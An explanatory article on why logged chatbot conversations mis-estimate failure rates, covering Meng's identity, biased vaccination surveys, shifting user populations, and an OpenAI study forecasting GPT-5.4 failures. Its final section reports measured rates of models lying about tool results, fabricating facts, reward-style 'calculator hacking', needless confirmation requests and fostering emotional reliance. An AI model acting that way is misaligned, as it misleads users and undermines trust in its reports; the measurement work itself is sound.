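The square root measures data quantity. It is 0 when the log holds every conversation, 0.33 when it holds 90% of them, 1 when it holds half and 9.95 when it holds 1%. The value depends on the fraction of conversations logged, not the number. Ten million conversations are about 91% of the total for a product that handled eleven million, but 0.1% for one that handled ten billion.

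The standard deviation, σ, measures how much outcomes vary between conversations. If every conversation had the same outcome, one would be enough. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate *p*, σ is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.5 if the model fails half the time and 0.01 if it fails 10 times per 100,000.

*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of methods for data not drawn at random, describes data quality, ρ, as the only one of the three factors that an analyst controls. A developer cannot calculate ρ from the log alone, because the log contains no conversations with R equal to 0. The developer would have to learn the true rate from another source and then solve the identity for ρ.

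### What a log of 90% is worth

Meng's identity gives the same error as the undercoverage formula in the previous section. In that section's example, a log that missed 10% of replies understated a true rate of 13 per 100,000 by 3 per 100,000. For that log, ρ is about −0.008, the quantity term is 0.33 and σ is 0.0114.

Meng also converts an error into an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would typically be as far off. This is approximately *f*/(1 − *f*) divided by ρ squared, or about 144,000 replies for this log. If the log held 90% of ChatGPT's daily consumer messages, it would contain well over two billion but estimate this failure rate no better than 144,000 picked at random from all traffic.

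Developers usually grade a random sample of the log, which does not change the expected error either. If a developer grades one in a thousand of these logged replies, the quantity term rises a hundredfold, from 0.33 to 33, but ρ shrinks by the same factor, from −0.008 to −0.00008, so the expected error is still −3 per 100,000. A data defect correlation therefore means little without the recorded fraction.

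### The big data paradox

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Meng used a large online survey to estimate a data defect correlation of about −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump, which means his voters were slightly less likely to report their choice. Suppose pollsters had pooled answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. The quantity term would be 9.95 and σ about 0.5, so the pooled figure would put Trump's support about 2.5 percentage points too low. A random sample of 400 people is typically off by about as much.

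The usual margin of error for 2.3 million answers is about 0.06 percentage points, but a margin that reflected their real accuracy would be about 5 points. The usual formula covers sampling error but not self-selection, so the interval narrows around the wrong value as the sample grows. Meng named this the big data paradox.

The confidence interval from a small sample is wide enough to include the truth fairly often, even when the sample is biased. By Meng's calculation, a nominal 95% interval contains the truth at least half the time if the bias is smaller than two standard errors. At five standard errors it almost never does. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), which applies the identity to a 2024 US election poll, shows that if the correlation and the recorded fraction stay fixed, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample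 size. Four times as many answers therefore put the estimate twice as many standard errors from the truth.

The statistician Andrew Gelman doubted that this was a paradox. In a 2021 blog post, *unrepresentative big surveys*, he pointed out that collecting more data does not in itself increase bias, and that a smaller version of the same survey would be just as biased. Meng replied that the problem is error bars that count only sampling error. The two positions are compatible, because if a developer grades ten times as many logged conversations, the estimate is no more biased than before but its error bars are more misleading.

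### Three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination

Researchers rarely know the true answer to a survey question, but in early 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was compiling counts of vaccine doses given across the country. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared these counts with three online surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose.

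| | Delphi–Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | About 250,000 a week | About 75,000 every two weeks | About 1,000 a wave |
| People invited | Active Facebook users | Households with a known email address or mobile number | A panel recruited by post, with internet access supplied to those without it |
| Main weighting variables | Age, gender, state | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | Age, gender, education, race, region, income, political party |
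| Error by mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

Both large surveys overestimated how many people were vaccinated. Allowing for a 5% inaccuracy in the CDC's imperfect counts puts the Facebook survey's error between 14 and 20 points. But with 250,000 responses, the survey's margin of error was about a quarter of a point. Bradley and colleagues calculated that its effective sample size in April 2021 was less than 10.

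The United States has about 255 million adults, so 250,000 responses give a quantity term of about 32. With σ close to 0.5, a data defect correlation of only about 0.01 was enough to cause the 17-point error.

Axios–Ipsos's 95% interval contained the CDC figure in 10 of its 11 waves. This was partly because the interval was wide, at around three points either side, but its estimates were also much closer to that figure.

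All three organisations had weighted their results, counting some people's answers more heavily so that the sample resembled the adult population. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and its weighted sample still had nearly 20 points too few people without a four-year degree. Those people were less likely to be vaccinated, which explains part of the error. But the Household Pulse weighted by education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May.

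To separate the effect of weighting from that of recruitment, Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave from March by age and gender alone, roughly as the Facebook survey did. This increased the estimate's error by one point, leaving it about 2 points too high. The Facebook survey was 11 points too high in the same period, so most of the gap between the two surveys came from who was invited and who answered. In that Axios–Ipsos wave, 21 of 995 respondents came from homes without internet access, and leaving them out raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a point.

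Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC figure. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) found that in India the Facebook survey had errors of 25 to 45 percentage points, while a telephone survey about a tenth of its size had errors of 5 to 20 points. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) examined 34 surveys of vaccination in Germany and found that 29 differed significantly from the benchmark, 24 of which were too high.

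### The objections of the Facebook survey's designers

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey at Carnegie Mellon University, replied to an early version of the paper in *Big data, big problems*. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination but argue that the data defect correlation is a poor general measure of a survey's quality.

They argue in part that the correlation applies only to estimating an average for a whole population. They designed the survey to detect local rises in illness quickly, which needs many responses in each area and can work even if every estimate is too high by a similar amount. They also tested how well it ranked the states by vaccination rate. On 27 March, when few people were eligible and the states differed little, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank them as well as the survey did. By summer it would have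 needed 15,000 to 20,000. An effective sample size of 10 or 20 is clearly the wrong description of a survey that can rank states this well.

They also show that the correlation can rise while people's willingness to respond stays the same. In their invented example, half the population is sceptical of vaccines, and sceptics are half as likely as others to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. When 20% of non-sceptics are vaccinated, the true rate is 15% and the survey estimate is 18%. When 80% of them are vaccinated, the true rate is 60% and the survey estimate is 72%. The error quadruples and the correlation roughly triples. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

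The other main objection concerns measurement error, meaning wrong answers. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine a perfect random sample in which an intimidating interviewer makes everyone claim to be vaccinated. Solving the identity for the "data defect correlation" would give a large value, although the sample has no defect. They also imagine a survey that only vaccinated people answer, half of whom misread the question. If half the population is vaccinated, the estimate is right by accident, and the calculated correlation is zero despite extreme self-selection.

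This could matter in the real comparison, because the surveys worded the question differently. The two large ones asked whether the respondent had received a vaccine. Axios–Ipsos asked whether the respondent personally knew anyone who had, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. Some people may have been less likely to claim falsely that they were vaccinated when they could say that a relative was. No experiment compared the wordings on the same population, so the size of this effect is unknown. Bradley and colleagues accept that measurement error stops their figure from being a true correlation, but maintain that the effective sample size is still valid because they calculate it from the total error.

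Later evidence supports each side on a different point. Yang and colleagues found that the US Facebook survey had a median effective sample size of 15 for the vaccination rate, but about 2,000 for the gap between men and women and about 10,000 for the change from one week to the next. Subtracting one biased figure from another largely removes a steady bias, but the bias did not stay steady. In the exchange on Gelman's blog, Bradley and colleagues extended the comparison to December 2021 and found that the vaccination estimates from both large surveys levelled off in late July, while the CDC's count kept rising.

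Reinhart and Tibshirani are right that one number cannot grade a dataset for every purpose. But the identity still applies when a developer publishes a failure rate per 100,000 replies, because that rate is a population average, which the identity was built to analyze. Their point about measurement also applies, since a developer who calculated ρ from the total error would be mixing the grader's mistakes with the effect of gaps in the log.

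### Rare failures

Suppose that a chatbot company keeps only the conversations of users who opt in, and that these make up 1% of the total. The model's true failure rate is 10 per 100,000 conversations. Suppose also that the correlation between failing and being in the log is 0.001, which most researchers would treat as zero. Then

error = 0.001 × 9.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001, or 10 per 100,000

The error is as large as the rate itself, and the log shows 20 failures per 100,000.

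Here, a correlation of 0.001 means that a failing conversation is twice as likely as any other to be in the log. Of 100 million conversations, 10,000 contain a failure. The log holds one million conversations, and 200 of them contain a failure, a rate of 20 per 100,000. The log therefore includes 2% of the failing conversations (200 of 10,000) and 1% of the others (999,800 of 99,990,000).

A factor of two is believable because the public logs described in the previous section differ by much more. The share of user messages flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool was about 38 times as high in WildChat as in ShareGPT. A flagged message is not a model failure, but a model has more chances to produce disallowed content when users ask for it more often.

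Grading more of the log would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. The intervals below assume exactly the expected number of failures.

| Logged conversations graded | Failures found | 95% interval, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4 | 5 to 51 |
| 200,000 | 40 | 14 to 27 |
| 1,000,000 (the whole log) | 200 | 17 to 23 |

Only the smallest sample has an interval that includes the true rate of 10 failures per 100,000 conversations. The whole log has an effective sample size of about 10,000 conversations, and a random sample of that size would contain one failure on average.

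The log can also understate the failure rate. If failing conversations were half as likely as others to be recorded, ρ would be −0.0005 and the log would show 5 failures per 100,000 conversations. At about −0.001, the lowest possible value, the log would contain no failures. Meng warns against judging these correlations by ordinary standards because the mathematically possible range can be very narrow when an outcome is rare.

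Self-selection distorts a comparison between two models less, much as it did the weekly changes in vaccination. If the true failure rates are 10 and 5 per 100,000 and the log doubles both, it will show 20 and 10, so the second model still fails half as often as the first. This requires the log to exaggerate both models' failures by the same factor, which is reasonable to assume if both fail in the same kinds of conversation. If the second model's remaining failures are mostly with people who rarely opt in, the comparison will overstate its advantage.

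### A simulation with rated chatbot replies

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) demonstrated the problem on real conversations from PRISM, a dataset in which people talked to language models, rated every response from 1 to 100 and chose which response to continue from. Because all 68,371 responses were rated, the researchers knew the true average satisfaction and could check any estimate against it.

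Kawano and colleagues then imitated a biased log by sampling the responses that participants had chosen at 0.54 times the rate of those they had rejected. Chosen responses had an average rating of 82 and rejected ones 54, so the sample contained too many poor responses. When the sample was 5% of the data, the correlation between being sampled and the rating was about −0.03. By Meng's identity, that makes the sample's average rating too low by about an eighth of a standard deviation. They compare this bias to that of a typical online survey panel that anyone can join.

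The researchers repeated the sampling 100 times at each of several sample sizes and calculated averages and 95% intervals for 63 groups of conversations, treating each sample as if it were random. The bias persisted as the number of ratings grew, and the share of intervals that contained the true value fell well below 95%. In a separate analysis, they drew a tenth of the ratings at random within each group, and intervals around the plain averages contained the true value 95.0% of the time.

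The researchers chose the strength of the selection, so the simulation does not measure how biased any company's log is. Selection can be stronger when it depends directly on whether a user liked the reply. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated unhappy users who were up to 30 times as likely to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The plain average of the clicks was 25 to 43 percentage points off the true share of satisfactory replies.

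Having a language model score every response, including those without a human rating, would not have corrected the PRISM estimates. Kawano and colleagues' automated judge scored chosen responses only about 5 points higher than rejected ones, while participants scored them about 28 points higher. The judge's scores therefore reflected little of the difference that determined which responses entered the sample.

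## How the mix of users changes as a product spreads

Even a log that included every current customer would miss changes that happen after the developer takes its sample. The next model can receive different prompts from the old one because existing users have changed their habits, new people have started using the product, or new features have led to new uses.

The developer's response depends on why usage is changing. If existing users are changing their habits, the developer can track the change by sampling more recent conversations. New users are harder to anticipate because the log contains few or none of their conversations. The log also can't contain requests that use features that don't exist yet.

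### What newcomers do to a failure rate

Suppose a model fails 10 times per 100,000 replies to established users and 40 times per 100,000 replies to newcomers, who send 5% of messages. The overall rate is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 40 = 11.5 per 100,000. If the product grows quickly and newcomers now send 30% of messages, the rate becomes 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19 per 100,000. The overall rate has risen 65%, although neither the model nor its failure rate within each group has changed.

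The rise equals the increase in the newcomers' share multiplied by the difference between the two groups' rates, which is 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 per 100,000. The undercoverage formula also multiplies a share by a difference in rates.

Growth can also hide an improvement. The table adds a new model that fails a third less often than the old one in both groups.

| Failures per 100,000 replies | Newcomers send 5% of messages | Newcomers send 30% of messages |
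|---|---|---|
| Old model | 11.5 | 19.0 |
| New model | 7.7 | 12.7 |

A developer who compared the old model before the growth (11.5 failures per 100,000) with the new model after it (12.7) would conclude that the new model was slightly worse, when it is better for everybody. Testing both models on the same prompts avoids that mistake, but a forecast based on the old log would still be too low, at 7.7 failures per 100,000 when customers will experience 12.7.

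A developer who expects the growth may still struggle to allow for it. A sample of 200,000 replies from the earlier period would include about 10,000 replies to newcomers, about four of them failures. Four failures in 10,000 are consistent with a true rate of 11 to 102 per 100,000, so the forecast for the later mix could range from about 10 to 38 per 100,000.

It also matters why newcomers fare worse. If they are only inexperienced, the model will fail them less often as they learn, and the problem will fade when growth slows. But if they want different things from earlier users, then a year later the model will still fail them at a rate of 40 per 100,000. Which explanation is right depends on how much people change as they use a chatbot.

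### Individual habits on Bing Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson, whose data on Bing Copilot showed how unusual WildChat's users are, designed their study mainly to find this out. They excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the first three months of 2024, so people who appeared from April onwards were probably new. They followed 11,905 of these people until the end of September and compared the first and last quarters of each person's active days. They also sampled about 1,000 random conversations from each day to see how overall use was changing.

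Individual Copilot users changed little. Their messages became 6% to 10% more complex, measured by sentence length, and the share of tasks they completed rose by at most 2%. The corresponding changes across all users were about three times as large. Text generation, for instance, rose from 6.1% to 11.6% of all tasks between the first and last ten days of the study. People who used Copilot on ten days or fewer showed no significant change in what they used it for.

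To find out why the population's behavior had changed, Hicke and Tomlinson took people who had used Copilot on only one to four days, too few to learn much, and grouped them by when they started. Those who started later already behaved like the later population, so the change came from newcomers. Heavy users also differed from light users from their first days on Copilot, and the differences between these two groups were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals.

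This is good evidence that people tend to keep their habits, but it probably overstates how much newcomers changed overall Copilot use. The daily samples left out everyone who had used Copilot before April, so newcomers made up a larger share of them than of the product's full traffic. The comparison also uses averages, so individual changes in opposite directions would cancel out.

People who started using Copilot later behaved more like its heavy users, who completed more of their tasks, so newcomers may not always be harder to serve. Task completion is weak evidence, since two people labelling the same conversations agreed only 62% of the time, and it doesn't measure safety. Still, the factor of four in the worked example is an assumption, and on some products newcomers may lower the failure rate.

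Users may also form habits quickly. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, which analysed about 140,000 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users, found that people settled on their ways of phrasing requests within a few sessions and kept using a fairly small set of phrasings for a much wider range of tasks. A person's style may therefore stay the same while the subjects, which probably matter more for safety, continue to vary.

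Hicke and Tomlinson counted the different purposes and subjects in each quarter of a person's history and found that the number fell by 10% to 30%. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Both findings can be true because OpenAI's count of tasks is a running total, which cannot fall and can keep rising even while someone spends most of their time on the same few tasks.

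### Evidence that ChatGPT users did change

Chatterji and colleagues, by contrast, attribute most of the growth in personal use of ChatGPT in the year to June 2025 to changes within cohorts, meaning groups of people who signed up in the same period. Later cohorts used ChatGPT more for personal purposes, but the personal share among people who had joined by mid-2024 rose at nearly the same rate as the overall share.

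Some members of a cohort leave over time, and those who stay send more or fewer messages than before, so the cohort's average can change even if each person keeps having the same kinds of conversations. Following the same people avoids this problem.

For *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in those four countries to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, which came to 202,590 conversations between December 2022 and February 2026. A language model labelled each conversation by whether the user was mainly asking for information, asking for a task to be done, or expressing something, such as a feeling or a reflection. The share of expressive conversations rose from a few percent to about a fifth or more in every country.

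The researchers then compared the first three active months of 449 long-term users with their last three, typically 20 months apart. The expressive share rose by 13.7 percentage points on average, and for 81% of these users. It rose at nearly the same pace among people who had started in 2022 or 2023 as among those who had started in 2024, so later arrivals can't explain the rise.

The size of the expressive share is much less certain than its growth. One of the researchers labelled 194 conversations by hand and found that only 35% of those the model had classified as expressive actually were, while the model had identified 78% of the truly expressive ones. If those rates hold for the whole collection, a measured share of 20% corresponds to a true share of about 9%. Chatterji and colleagues, using a slightly different definition, found that expressive messages rose from just under 8% of all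 consumer ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to 13.8% a year later.

The participants came from a website that pays for small online tasks, and two thirds were men, so the shares don't describe the four countries' populations. Comparing each user's early and late months is sounder, because it can show that these people changed even if the sample isn't representative. But the comparison covers only people who kept using ChatGPT for at least a year.

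The most useful finding for safety testing came from one of the researchers, who read 100 expressive conversations from each country. Nearly all combined a personal disclosure with a request. One person listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does, and another had paid a large sum to an online seller who then stopped replying. A test set from 2023 would contain fewer prompts like these. A model could pass a test that asks only what the medicine does, yet overlook a dangerous symptom when a real user mentions one.

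The Copilot and four-country results conflict less than they seem to. A rise of 13.7 points over 20 months averages only about 4 points per six months, the length of the Copilot study. Individual users' habits can seem fixed between two model releases but still change a lot over the life of a product. A developer forecasting a few months ahead should probably worry more about newcomers than about changing habits, while one reusing a test set from two years ago should worry about both.

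### How quickly ChatGPT's users have changed

Chatterji and colleagues found that about 80% of ChatGPT's active users had typically masculine first names in the first few months after its launch in November 2022. By June 2025 the figure was 48%. Both figures exclude names the researchers could not classify. They also found that use was growing faster in lower-income countries.

The newest record is OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, which covers messages on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) examined the underlying files, which contain classifications of a million messages a month from adults.

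| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users with typically feminine first names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| Users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| Users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

The age figures cover only people who gave their age, and the gender figures rely on first names. Like OpenAI's test sets, the sample excludes people who opted out of training, so it can show how the mix of users is changing among the people it includes, but not whether the mix is changing in the same way among those who opted out.

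The series also can't be joined to the 2025 study. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI restated the earlier months when it enlarged the sample. Joining the two would show personal use falling from 73% in June 2025 to 67.8% in September 2026, but the restatement may account for the entire drop.

Since July 2023, the number of weekly users has grown fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries that rank low on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. These countries started with few users, so their growth rates don't show what share of users they now have. The language figures measure share directly. By June 2026, over half of active users wrote mainly in a language other than English.

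*How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026*, a quarterly update from OpenAI, lists the Dominican Republic and Haiti as the biggest climbers in its ranking of countries by messages per person. Japan came next, so the spread includes richer countries too. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages from people aged 35 and over rose over a year in nearly every country, and by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia.

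These changes are large over two years but small over the few months between model releases. The share of messages from users aged 18 to 24 fell by about a third of a percentage point a month. Even if the model failed everybody else four times as often as this group, at 40 per 100,000 against 10, three months of this decline would raise the overall rate by only about 0.3 per 100,000. The share from people aged 65 and over tripled, but with the same gap in failure rates, that would add only about 0.5 per 100,000 over the whole 26 months.

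The share of new users can change much faster. ChatGPT had almost 350 million weekly users at the end of November 2024 and more than 700 million by the end of July 2025, so at most half of the people using it in that July week could have been using it in the November week. A jump in newcomers' share of messages from 5% to 30% is believable during such growth. But the age and gender mix moved slowly while so many people joined, so the newcomers were probably similar to existing users in age and gender. A fourfold gap in failure rates between the two groups would have to come mainly from other differences, such as what they ask or how much they trust the answer.

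New features can change the mix even faster. Requests involving images and other media spiked in April 2025 after ChatGPT gained new image generation, then settled at a higher level than before. OpenAI released another image model in April 2026, and the media share rose again, to 7.8% of messages. A text-only log from the month before such a launch would be almost no help in predicting what people will try to do with the new feature.

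Features can also move conversations out of the log. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programming's share of ChatGPT messages fell because programmers moved to the API and to coding agents such as Codex. If so, people still ask models for programming help, but a test set built from ordinary ChatGPT conversations contains less of it each year.

A change in uses matters because models handle some uses better than others. Chatterji and colleagues had a language model judge from users' next messages whether they were satisfied. There were more than seven good reactions for every bad one in conversations about personal matters, games or small talk, compared with 2.7 in technical help and 1.7 in media requests. Average satisfaction would rise or fall with the mix of uses even if the model never changed. The rate of safety failures probably depends on the mix too, but the uses probably rank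 differently on safety than on satisfaction, since a user may be very satisfied with a reply that flatters them.

### Early adopters as a guide to later ones

The best evidence that results from early adopters can mislead comes from energy policy. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Hunt Allcott, 2015) studied a programme in which the company Opower sent households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Electricity companies across the United States tested the programme in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households.

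Each trial assigned households at random, so it gave a fair estimate of the programme's effect at its own site. But predictions from the first ten sites substantially overstated the savings at the next 101, even after Allcott used detailed household data to adjust for differences between sites. Companies in areas with more environmentalist customers had adopted the programme earlier, and those customers responded more strongly. Companies also tended to start with households that used a lot of energy and had more to save.

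So although the ten trials were good and agreed with one another, they were a poor guide to the rest of the country. An AI developer could be in the same position if it had made several accurate forecasts about similar customers and its next release reached different ones.

Opower's early customers were the ones its programme suited best, and a chatbot's early users may also be good at getting useful answers. But early chatbot users also include people who try to make the model misbehave, as the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations show. An early log could easily overstate how often a model produces disallowed content and understate how often it misleads somebody who trusts it completely. The comparison with Opower therefore doesn't establish whether early logs make a model look safer or less safe than it will be for later users.

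*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) directly compares early and late adopters of a chatbot. Its framework, LENS, divides WildChat's users into early, middle and late thirds by when they first appeared, and into low, medium and high volume by how many prompts they sent per day. Eight of the nine combinations had enough data to use.

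For each pair of groups, the researchers trained one small model to imitate the replies OpenAI's models had given to the first group's prompts. They trained a second copy the same way on the second group's prompts, then gave both models new prompts from the second group. GPT-4o judged which reply was better. The model trained on the first group lost 88% of these comparisons, won about 2%, and tied the rest.

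Prompts also differed between user groups and over time. MAUVE measures how similar two collections of text are, with 1 meaning they are alike. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other, while prompts from different user groups averaged 0.61 and prompts from different periods averaged 0.54.

LENS can't show that late adopters experience more safety failures. It measures how well training a small model (7 to 14 billion parameters) on one group's conversations prepares it to serve another group. A developer testing a finished model has the opposite problem, because the model stays the same while the prompts change. Also, the judge in LENS compared replies on general quality, so a losing reply might have been safe and only slightly less helpful.

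The 88% also doesn't isolate the effect of adopting late, because it averages all 56 pairings, including groups that joined at the same time but wrote different amounts. Some of the gap may come from repeated prompts. Heavy users often reused templates, so the training data drawn from their prompts could have included near copies of the test prompts. One of the researchers' examples of a later prompt is the Midjourney template that appears in WildChat more than 145,000 times. The similarity scores are more relevant to test sets than the contests are, because they show that prompts differ between groups and periods, but they don't show whether the differences affect safety.

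### How a deployed model shapes its own log

The current model partly determines which prompts are available to test its successor. If the current model refuses to discuss medicine doses, some users will rephrase the question, others will look elsewhere, and after a few weeks fewer will ask. The conversation log will then contain few questions about doses, so a new model that answers them recklessly will have few chances to fail a test built from that log. Once the new model is released, people will discover that it answers these questions and start asking them again.

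A model can also lead people to write prompts that they would not have sent to its predecessor. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could not tell whether people had learned that disclosing more gets them better answers or whether ChatGPT had become more conversational and encouraged them to disclose. If the model was responsible, a test set built from conversations with the older, less conversational version would contain too few personal disclosures even if ChatGPT's users had stayed the same.

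A new release can also disrupt users' habits. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* found that WildChat users began to vary their phrasing again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. People may therefore be least predictable in the first weeks after a launch, when the developer most wants its forecast to be accurate.

The users a model serves worst tend to leave soonest. In a hypothetical group of ten users, one makes difficult requests, which the model gets wrong 2% of the time. It fails the other nine users 0.1% of the time. Each user plans to send 100 messages but leaves after the first failure. If nobody left, the failure rate would be 0.29%. Because users leave, the one with difficult requests sends about 43 messages on average and the others about 95 each, so the log shows a failure rate of 0.19%. A better model would keep that user longer and so receive more difficult requests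 than the log suggests.

Unsafe replies alone are probably too rare to drive many users away. At 40 failures per 100,000 replies, someone who sends 100 messages has about a 4% chance of receiving one. Unhelpful replies are far more common, and they distort a safety measurement if the users they drive away are also more likely to receive unsafe ones. That could be true of people who write in a language the model handles badly.

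In the same WildChat study, users whose early prompts were more varied stayed longer. This is only a correlation, and people with more reasons to use a chatbot might both vary their prompts and stay. Either way, a log sampled by message would over-represent users with more varied prompts.

Bans can make a new model look safer than it is. If a company gets better at detecting misuse and closes more accounts, a test set that leaves out banned users will contain fewer forbidden requests. The next model's measured failure rate will fall even if it would answer each request as the old model did. OpenAI's analysis of how people's use grows after sign-up also leaves out banned users, so outsiders cannot use it to estimate how many difficult conversations the bans remove.

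## How well past conversations have predicted a new model's failures

Changes in a product's users and their requests could make old conversations a poor guide to a new model's failures. In an OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues used conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would fail in each of 20 ways, then measured the failures after release. The forecasts were useful for failures whose frequency changed a lot, but across all 20 categories they were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had.

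### How deployment simulation works

The method has six steps.

1. Researchers draw prefixes at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. The new model writes the next reply in an environment that imitates the product, including tools such as web search.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list and freeze the grader's instructions for every category.
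5. The share of replies that the grader marks as failures in each category becomes the forecast.
6. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show how a user would respond to the new model. Any earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

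The study used 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they reply. Eleven of the 20 categories cover unsafe or disallowed replies, such as hate and sexual material. Most of the other nine cover misleading behaviour, such as inventing the result of a search.

### Two rival forecasts and three sets of results

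Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. The first used GPT-5.2's measured failure rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4. The second used Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's collection of prompts on which earlier models had failed. For each category, the researchers plotted the scores of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on these prompts against their failure rates in real traffic, fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales, and used it to predict GPT-5.4's failure rate from its score. They could do this for only nine categories, and a line fitted to three points is a weak baseline.

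The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the revised forecasts were blind, but they came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4.

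The registered test scored each forecast by how unlikely the observed number of failures was under it, then averaged the scores across categories. The p-values below give the probability of an average at least as favourable to the simulation as the one observed, if neither method were better.

| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Beat GPT-5.2's rates | p | Beat Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
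| Registered 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Revised 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The March forecasts, the only ones that existed before release, did not convincingly beat either rival method. The April forecasts clearly beat Challenging Prompts, but after seeing the outcomes the researchers found two mistakes that had favoured the simulation. One was in the calculation of the Challenging Prompts estimates, and the other was a transcription error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Because they made the corrections after seeing the results, the researchers say the final comparison with Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmation, despite its p-value.

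### Predicting whether failures will rise or fall

The simulation's best result was in predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with Challenging Prompts on nine categories across three releases, for 27 cases in total. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7. The gap was narrower across all 27 cases, where the simulation was correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

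Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts were about extremism. No model had failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the prediction at each release was no change, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 predictions and Challenging Prompts on 7 of 10.

The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of extremism failures would rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but this success rests on very few cases. It predicted a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, which is roughly one case versus two in about 200,000 replies. The actual rate rose to 4.6 per 100,000.

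Only 4 of the 13 large changes come from the blind GPT-5.4 forecast, and the simulation predicted all four correctly. Its one error among the 13 was in disallowed sexual content. Both methods predicted a lower rate for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1, but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

### Predicting the rate itself

The table shows failures per 100,000 replies for nine of the 20 categories. "Confirmation hacking" means asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task, and "emotional reliance" means encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot in a harmful way.

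| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
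| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Some forecasts were very accurate. GPT-5.4 misreported the results of its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. But it also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, and the rate tripled instead. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given a forecast too low by a factor of about 3.

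OpenAI's headline figure, a median error of a factor of 1.5, is less impressive than it sounds. Across the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the forecasts and the reuse of GPT-5.2's rates both had a median error of about 1.5.

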